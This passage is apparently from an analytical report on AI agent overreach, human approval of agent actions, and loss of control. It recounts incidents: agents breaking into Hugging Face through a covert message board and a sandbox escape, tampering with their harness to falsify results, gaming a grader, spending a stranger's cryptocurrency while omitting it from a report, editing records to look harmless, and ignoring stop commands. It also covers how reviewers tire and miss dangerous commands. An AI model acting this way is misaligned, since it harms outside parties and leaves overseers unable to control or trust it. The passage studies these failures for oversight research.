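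Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

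The institute had made such behaviour easier. It had opened the internet to the agents so that they could download tools, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its monitoring raised an alarm only afterwards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox.

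AI researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions behind the incident, in which people built the agents to hack and the agents did so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. He argues that developers still haven't managed to prevent this, despite having enormous financial reasons to do so.

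Mitchell's objection does not settle the matter, because agents have reportedly overstepped outside hacking tests too. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes two cases from ordinary work that did not call for hacking. OpenAI models assigned to look up public data broke into the live systems and took records that were not public. Another model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

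### Three explanations for overreach

Suppose the pay-report agent emails the full salary file to a manager. It may have misread its scope, perhaps because someone asked it to "share the figures" and it took this to include names. It may instead have pursued the task by any available means, using email because the shared folder was down and the report was due. Or it may have sought reach for its own sake, in which case we would expect it to collect access the report did not need and keep it afterward. Omohundro predicted something like this when he argued that advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources.

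Many of the milder cases probably happen because the agent misreads the request. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and an agent that lists them but also deletes some. The deletions do nothing to complete the list, so the agent seems to have interpreted the request too broadly. People can also disagree about what a request covers. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human grader marked this as going beyond the request, but the model acting as judge did not.

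Overall, however, more reasoning did not help, though it should have if agents were misreading their scope through carelessness. A misread scope also doesn't fit the worst of the UK cases, in which the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after people challenged it in public. This suggests that the agent's reasoning had registered that they might object.

The agent may have misjudged whether the people were real. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world and when it treated events as part of a fictional test, and it has so far found evidence of both. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for a fictional character has misunderstood its situation rather than its permissions, which would call for a different remedy.

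The evidence best supports the explanation that agents extend their reach because they pursue their task by any available means. In Irregular's experiment, agents proposed retraining less often when an easier repair was available, as one would expect if retraining was only a way to fix the application. AISI concludes that its agents overstepped to solve the challenge, and that near-impossible tasks seem to push models towards more transgressive solutions. The model in Kovacs's report took a stranger's funds because it had none of its own. According to METR (2026), even the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face grew out of agents' attempts to fool the scorer of their own test.

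Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name fits because a genie in a story grants a wish by means the wisher would never have accepted. It also fits what happened with Steinberger's voice message, although he was pleased with the result.

There is little evidence that agents seek reach for its own sake. The agents that Shapira and colleagues observed had plenty of opportunities to extend their reach but rarely did. Some runs look like a search for power but have a more ordinary explanation. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace. The agent listed the programs running on the machine, searched folders outside its workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps. At high reasoning effort, this model often kept exploring instead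 of finishing its work, so it was probably just failing to stop.

One agent left accounts for others, and OpenAI's models wrote instructions for their next contexts. These cases come closer to agents extending their own reach, because the effects continued beyond the session in which the agent acted. But the accounts were for agents working on the same challenge. The instructions may have had a similarly narrow origin, because they came from reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns a good score.

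Researchers have also mainly tested whether agents overstep their limits to complete a task. In another set of the UK institute's tests, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute defines cheating as an out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, so gathering access unrelated to the task would not count. AuthorizationBench gives an agent about five minutes, which leaves it little time to benefit from spare access. A better test would leave an irrelevant key within an agent's reach for several weeks and record whether the agent took it, kept it and used it.

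An agent that takes a key gains the same access whatever its reason, but the reason affects how an operator can prevent it. If agents exceed their limits to get past obstacles, an operator can reduce the problem by checking that each task is possible within those limits, making the permitted route easy to use, and telling the agent that it may stop and report failure. These measures would do little to stop an agent that sought access for its own sake.

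### What a ban would have stopped

As with the voice message, most of the overreach in these studies involved no self-modification. Each AuthorizationBench run was a single short task, and the forbidden actions, such as posting, deleting and sending, were ones the agents could take from the start. A freeze would have prevented almost none of these failures.

A ban on self-modification would have stopped the agent in Irregular's experiment, provided access controls kept the agent from changing the stored weights or deploying a model. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether the agent may change the model at all and on how people evaluate and approve the resulting model. An operator could apply both without foreseeing that a complaint about wrong outputs might lead to retraining.

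Supporters of a ban can also cite the wider pattern. If an agent will use whatever means are available, it will sometimes modify itself when it can, and a ban removes that option.

But an agent can leave things for later agents without touching any file the operator protects. The accounts and messages in the UK incident were on a public website, where later agents used them as a shared memory. Locking the agent's instructions, skills and notes would not have prevented this, but restricting its internet access would have.

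Least privilege would prevent much of the rest. An operator could give the agent in the compiling task a forum account that can read but not post, and could deny an agent that reviews emails the power to delete them. AuthorizationBench deliberately omitted such limits, so its 19.2% applies to agents restricted only by their instructions. Tight permissions don't help with the show dates, because no setting on the agent's account can distinguish the dates from the guest list next to them. The operator then depends on the agent to ask before it sends, and on a person to read the question properly.

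## Does human approval keep the operator in control?

Human approval protects an operator only if the reviewer notices a bad change and refuses it. Researchers have begun to measure how often people do this, mostly in experiments on single actions, such as sending a message or running a command, rather than lasting changes to an agent. These experiments are still informative because an operator who approves a new skill also has to read a request, judge it and answer, usually in the middle of other work.

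### Eighteen actions in one simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an AI assistant through the same 18 scripted actions. The user's requests required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached, for instance by trying to read the user's bank transactions, permanently delete an old timesheet and buy a $25 lounge pass.

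One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let eight required actions through and referred the other ten to the person. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own standing rules |
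|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. The difference between them and the group that approved every action was statistically significant, but the difference between them and the model-screened group was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomly assigned sample.

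The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. The rules did reduce interruptions, but the time saved was small enough to be due to chance.

The results from the model-screened group weaken the case for human sign-off even more. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved them 46% of the time.

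Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The call was outside the request but harmless, and many participants probably liked the idea, so not every approval was a mistake. Excluding that call, the group that had to approve every action stopped 68% of the overreaching actions, but about a third of that group let the assistant read private messages. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had said beforehand they would never allow.

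The requests were in plain language and the session was too short to tire anyone, so real reviewers might do worse. But participants may have been careless because no actual money or messages were at risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an operator can't rely on that feeling as a sign that approval is working.

### What a high approval rate can show

Programmers who use coding agents face many more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier that year, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Even new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions,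 according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

We would expect high approval rates both from careless reviewers and from careful reviewers of a well-behaved agent, so a 97% approval rate does not show that nobody is reading the requests. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who catches 18 of them and refuses nothing else approves 98.2% of the requests, while one who catches only three approves 99.7%. The first reviewer protects the operator much better, but their approval rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Real reviewers also refuse harmless requests for reasons of taste or convenience, which can obscure that small difference.

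Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they clearly read some requests. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, and a user may reject a plan because it would build the wrong feature, without noticing any danger.

To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, an operator has to show them something they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

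Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic screening, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. The figures still show that routine approval can be a poor check. Yan's participants did much better, probably because they read descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions" instead of commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in setup.py.

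### Reviewing a finished piece of work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment that most closely resembles approving an agent's new skill. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete small programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

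Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have caught few of the mistakes. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just approved several good changes is in a poor state to judge the next one.

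Programmers describe the same decline. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect only tiredness or a deadline.

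Researchers call this approval fatigue. A tired reviewer may recover after a rest, but in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to warn that people who hand work to a machine also gradually lose the skills they need to check it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them enough practice to keep their skills. Their position paper does not test whether these measures improve the review of AI agents.

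### Four bad changes in two hundred

Even a good reviewer will miss something eventually. Suppose an agent proposes n changes, a share b of them are bad, and the reviewer catches a share c of the bad ones. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one bad change slips through is

1 − (1 − b(1 − c))ⁿ

If 2% of changes are bad and a reviewer catches 90% of those, each change has a 0.2% chance of being both bad and missed. Over 200 changes, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%.

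The table varies only the reviewer's catch rate. On average, four of the 200 changes are bad.

| Bad changes caught | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 39% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 14% | 3.4 | 97% |

A fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% doubles the number of bad changes that reviewers miss, so it does as much damage as doubling the number of changes. The last three rows are close to what reviewers achieved in the experiments above. Those rates come from different tasks, so they don't predict how well an operator would review an agent's skills, but 90% looks optimistic for a person who reviews changes quickly. The 2% is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable figure for what share of an ordinary agent's changes are bad.

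In practice, a reviewer's misses tend to cluster. A reviewer who doesn't recognise one kind of bad change will probably miss it every time, and a tired reviewer may miss several in an afternoon. For a given catch rate, this clustering makes it somewhat more likely that no bad changes get through, but also more likely that several get through together. Unlike a bad action, a bad skill stays in the agent until somebody finds it.

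### The instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost

Human approval can keep the operator in control only if the agent asks for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting email without waiting for her approval.

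Yue saw this on her phone and wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and end its processes.

Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says it deleted hundreds of emails. The smaller loss seems more likely, because one of the agent's commands in Yue's screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

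Yue blames compaction, in which the software compresses a long session to keep it within the model's limit, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believes this removed the instruction to wait. This is her own diagnosis, and it doesn't explain why her later messages failed to stop the agent. Still, it shows how a trial can build confidence in an agent without testing a condition that matters, in this case the size of the inbox.

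Yue's rule existed only as text that the agent had to retain and follow. She could have enforced the rule outside the agent by connecting the agent to her email through an account that could read messages but not delete them. The agent would have listed the messages it suggested deleting, and a separate program would have deleted them only after she approved. If the agent had lost her instruction, its attempts to delete email would have failed with errors.

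Her attempts to stop it differed in the same way. A chat message works only if the agent reads it and complies, while ending the process doesn't depend on the agent. A ban on self-modification that exists only in an agent's instructions also depends on the agent complying.

An enforced rule guarantees that the request reaches a person, but that person may approve it without reading it. A refusal can also block less than the person intended. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The programmer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Blocking one command can leave other ways to get the same result, so the operator has to restrict access to whatever the command would have reached.

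### Asking about fewer changes

Defenders of human approval can accept that people review badly when an agent asks them to approve everything. They propose requiring approval only for changes that widen an agent's permissions, and leaving the rest to automatic tests or a change plan approved in advance.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows with a simulation why this could help. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of a correct review is

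r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests correctly, but is right only 60% of the time after 45 requests and 20% of the time from 65 onward. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by a coding agent. When the system asked the reviewer about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 64% of the actions, only 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without any review.

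The reviewer was also harder to exploit when the system asked for approval less often. An attack that hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time against a system that asked about most routine actions, and never against one that asked about a quarter of them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect real attackers to try to tire reviewers in this way.

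These results follow from Turan's assumption about how people tire. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is evidence for such a decline, but they started from a much lower level. Even if they had stayed as fresh as they were at the beginning, they would have missed about five of every six dangerous commands. In Yan's study, asking people about ten actions instead of 18 didn't make them noticeably better at refusing the bad ones, though neither number is large enough to cause much fatigue.

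A better reason to ask people about fewer changes is that they may take more care over the ones that matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, and nobody has checked them against what people actually do.

Asking for approval less often doesn't by itself reduce the number of bad changes either. If all four bad changes in the earlier example widen permissions, the operator still has to catch four, but among 20 requests instead of 200. Nobody reviews changes that don't widen permissions, like a note that links refunds to good ratings. The operator needs other limits for those, such as a cap on refunds.

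### Reviewing changes in groups

An operator could instead collect a week's changes and review them together. This especially helps with self-modification, because a reviewer who sees the new tools side by side is more likely to notice that one reads salaries and another sends email. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans also suggests that people engage more with a whole proposal than with its individual steps.

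The evidence that grouping makes people more accurate is weak. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the record of a completed task. With the standard display, which lists every step, participants missed small errors that spoiled the result. The researchers then designed a summary that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the summary helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully affect their overall accuracy. With the summary, participants who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right.

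Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. But a good summary can evidently make a bad result more convincing, and an operator who groups changes will need to summarise them. The reviewer should at least be able to open the actual change, and the agent that proposed it shouldn't write the summary.

### Letting a second system screen first

Screening by a second model has the strongest evidence of the three proposals. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast check flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower check reasons about the flagged ones. The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. If the screening model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

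This screen blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic had shown to its testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The screen did less well on real cases, missing 17% of the 52 actions Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

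Adding a person after the screen would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the screen alone. If the two made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the screen let through, but they caught only six. Commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so an operator can't calculate the combined error rate by multiplying the two separate rates. A specialist with time to investigate might add much more than a paid tester clicking through requests.

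The screen also wasn't designed to check every change an agent might make to itself. By default, its rules block an agent from altering its own permission settings, which is the most obvious case. But according to Anthropic's account of the design, edits to files inside the project folder aren't screened, because programmers can review them later. An agent could therefore save a flawed script there, and the screen couldn't stop it until the agent tried to run it. An operator who wants to screen lasting changes has to keep skills, memory and instructions where every edit is checked.

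## Does unapproved change lead to loss of control?

Operators who forbid self-modification fear a mistake they can't undo. A reviewer who approves a bad skill but later deletes it still controls the agent. Some definitions of losing control are much stricter than others, so how close today's agents have come to it depends partly on the definition.

### Whose control, and how much of it

The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control strictly, as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. This excludes a slower process in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them.

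*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

The two definitions differ mainly in whose control matters. Suppose the pay-report agent changed some passwords and locked its company out, but the firm that hosts the server could still switch the agent off. This would be a loss of control under the institute's definition, because the company could no longer control the agent, but not under the international one, because somebody could still stop it easily.

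The definitions also treat irreversible harm differently. Nobody can recall a salary file once it has leaked to strangers' computers, so a single leak might count as loss of control under the institute's wording, although the institute plainly means larger events. The international definition depends on whether people can regain control of the system, not on whether they can repair the damage.

Apollo Research found similar disagreement across the field. Some definitions implicitly include failures that already happen, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Apollo therefore separates deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. Without this kind of distinction, people who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether it counts as loss of control.

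### From a saved script to a lasting loss

An unapproved change would have to pass through four stages to become a lasting loss of control. The pay-report agent's mail program can illustrate them:

1. **The agent gains reach.** It writes the program and can now send salaries outside the company.
2. **The change persists or spreads.** The agent saves the program as a skill, and other agents start to use it.
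3. **Overseers miss it.** The security team monitors the files but not the mail.
4. **Correction fails.** The team finds the program and deletes it, but copies survive, or the agents restore it.

There is plenty of evidence for the first three stages. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of AuthorizationBench runs, unsafe skills caused harm in new sessions in 15 of 21 combinations, and Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Irregular's coding agent went through the first two stages in a single job when it replaced a model that other services shared. But these figures come from different agents in different tests, several of which were designed to provoke failure, so multiplying them would not give the probability of a disaster.

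Evidence for the fourth stage is much thinner. Summer Yue's agent ignored her messages, for example, but it stopped when she ended its processes.

According to the international report, loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. An operator can do the most about the setting, which includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can access, and what it is allowed to do there.

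### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible.

The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they could all install software from a shared internal store. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could create folders in the store whose names other agents could read, and it used a folder name to ask for help.

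*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages on the improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

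The agents turned to Hugging Face only after they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and posted them on the board. A day later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they soon had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure.

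OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that worried them, so they could have earned full marks days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

The incident also shows how a change can persist without any agent editing its own files. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, during training. OpenAI erased it on 6 July, when it replaced the store after an outage, but agents had a new one running two days later. On 19 July, agents using a different model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

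Some of the behaviour may have persisted in the weights too. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes training tasks in which an agent was rewarded for results it got by going outside the intended bounds, which made similar behaviour more likely. Nobody had approved that change, although OpenAI had approved the training. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common.

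People saw parts of this but failed to connect them. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found agents using the store to exchange messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the store. They fixed the weakness and allowed testing to resume. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

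Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of individual runs and found at most six agents that had considered alerting a person. No agent sent an alert, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part.

### What a ban on self-modification would have changed

The attack combined access the agents already had, abilities OpenAI had not foreseen, and knowledge that no single agent had. The access was ordinary, since any agent that could install software could also post messages, and the Hugging Face credentials were on the public internet.

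OpenAI knew its models were good at hacking, which the test measured, but it did not expect them to find several unknown weaknesses and combine them into a way out of the sandbox. This made the abilities emergent in the sense that matters to an operator. The agents did not acquire them by modifying themselves during the test. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and the agents applied both traits where nobody wanted them.

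Pooling knowledge then made the attack much larger. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. For example, some agents that were about to finish left scripts to report on the grading process. Each report would arrive after the agent that left the script had stopped running, so only agents still using the board could learn from it.

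Wijk and colleagues say they cannot tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader.

A ban on self-modification would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the agents did not need to change their weights, instructions or saved skills to carry it out. A ban should arguably cover the message board too, as a form of shared memory. But to enforce that, OpenAI would have had to stop the agents from writing to the store, which is a restriction on access. It later removed the store from that research environment.

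In at least 96 runs, agents modified their own harness by tampering with the software that carried out their commands, so that the recorded result differed from the real one. A ban on self-modification would have forbidden this, but file permissions might not have enforced the ban, because the agents had already broken out of the containers that separated them from that software. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on this tampering. The tampering that Wijk and colleagues found was limited to small tests.

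OpenAI has evidence that other safeguards would have worked better. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents in a later test were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and harness OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. It also estimates that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident. But no such monitor was running on these tests in July, and even a mediocre one might have caught agents openly discussing stolen credentials.

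One of OpenAI's new rules comes closer to requiring approval for self-modification. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it uses reinforcement learning to teach tool use to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives people a chance to notice bad behaviour before training reinforces it.

### How people stopped the agents

Most of the agents leading the attack stopped running early on 12 July. Nobody has established why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. When its connection failed, at least one agent decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

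Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate properly. Its staff stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the message board and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, they had reported shutting down the family of models behind the attack, but six days later they found another version still in use.

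These measures worked without the agents' cooperation, and people regained control without extreme cost, so the incident falls short of the international report's definition. It is harder to classify under the institute's definition, because OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time if it had understood what was happening, but it did not understand for days, and nobody can undo the copying of private data.

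Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. The break-in has several features of level 4, including measurable harm and at least three warning signs in a single case. The agents gave malicious code innocent descriptions, acquired resources without authorisation, and coordinated with one another in ways that escaped human control, which the institute counts as a form of manipulation. But level 4 also refers to widespread incidents in deployed products, and these agents were in an internal test. The break-in did not reach level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work, because those measures worked in July.

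OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident is good evidence that agents can pass through the first three stages of the chain, and that a first attempt at correction can fail, as it did when the message board returned in July. But it provides little evidence about whether people could shut down agents that were trying to survive, because these agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents aimed to hide from people.

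Even that finding is uncertain. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

### When safety depends on limited ability

A company may think its models will not cause a catastrophe because they are unable to, because they have no tendency to try, or because people could catch and stop them. The first reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

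Anthropic publishes its own estimates of this risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it noted that the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

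The international report relies largely on the first reason. It found that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would allow it. Agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. But the report noted that the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in July many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days.

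Existing models are reassuring because their abilities are limited, but this is much less reassuring about their successors. If a company released a far more capable model with the same training and safeguards, this reason for confidence would be gone. Before the model was in wide use, the company would need better evidence that it was well behaved, or that people could contain it if it was not.

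Supporters of sign-off worry about an agent that passes its tests and then improves itself, because the change could undermine the conclusion that the agent is too limited to be dangerous. Retraining its model or acquiring the means to work unattended for weeks could do this, but saving a better way to format a spreadsheet would not.

### When AI helps build its successor

At an AI laboratory, the change can be a whole new model. AI agents write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model, which then helps build the one after it. People still approve each training run, but as the agents do more of the work, those people depend more on code they have not read and results they have not checked. They also find it harder to predict what a more capable successor will do, a problem known as Vingean uncertainty.

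OpenAI and Anthropic have set thresholds for AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise either from an agent that outperforms human research scientists or from progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

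These thresholds depend on how much a model can do, regardless of whether a person approved each step. The threshold based on speed is also reached late, because a laboratory that waits for three months of progress at five times the old rate will already have made 15 months' worth of progress. The other measure avoids this delay but requires someone to decide what makes an AI system better than a research scientist.

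In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument. Other companies face the same question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

A laboratory can also slow down its training. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI reports that this work has been costly and has delayed its most advanced research.

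Such a pause is a kind of freeze for a laboratory, giving people time to examine a model before they train it further or use it to help produce the next one. How useful the pause is depends on what they do with the time. In the Hugging Face case, the alert that led OpenAI to the July message board came 11 days after the board was created, and OpenAI realised what its agents had done almost eight weeks after the first internal sighting of such activity. A laboratory with poor monitoring could easily learn nothing important from a two-week pause, while a day or two might be enough with good monitoring.

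### The case against the whole chain

Some experts consider loss of control implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They can make a good case for this without disputing anything that happened in July.

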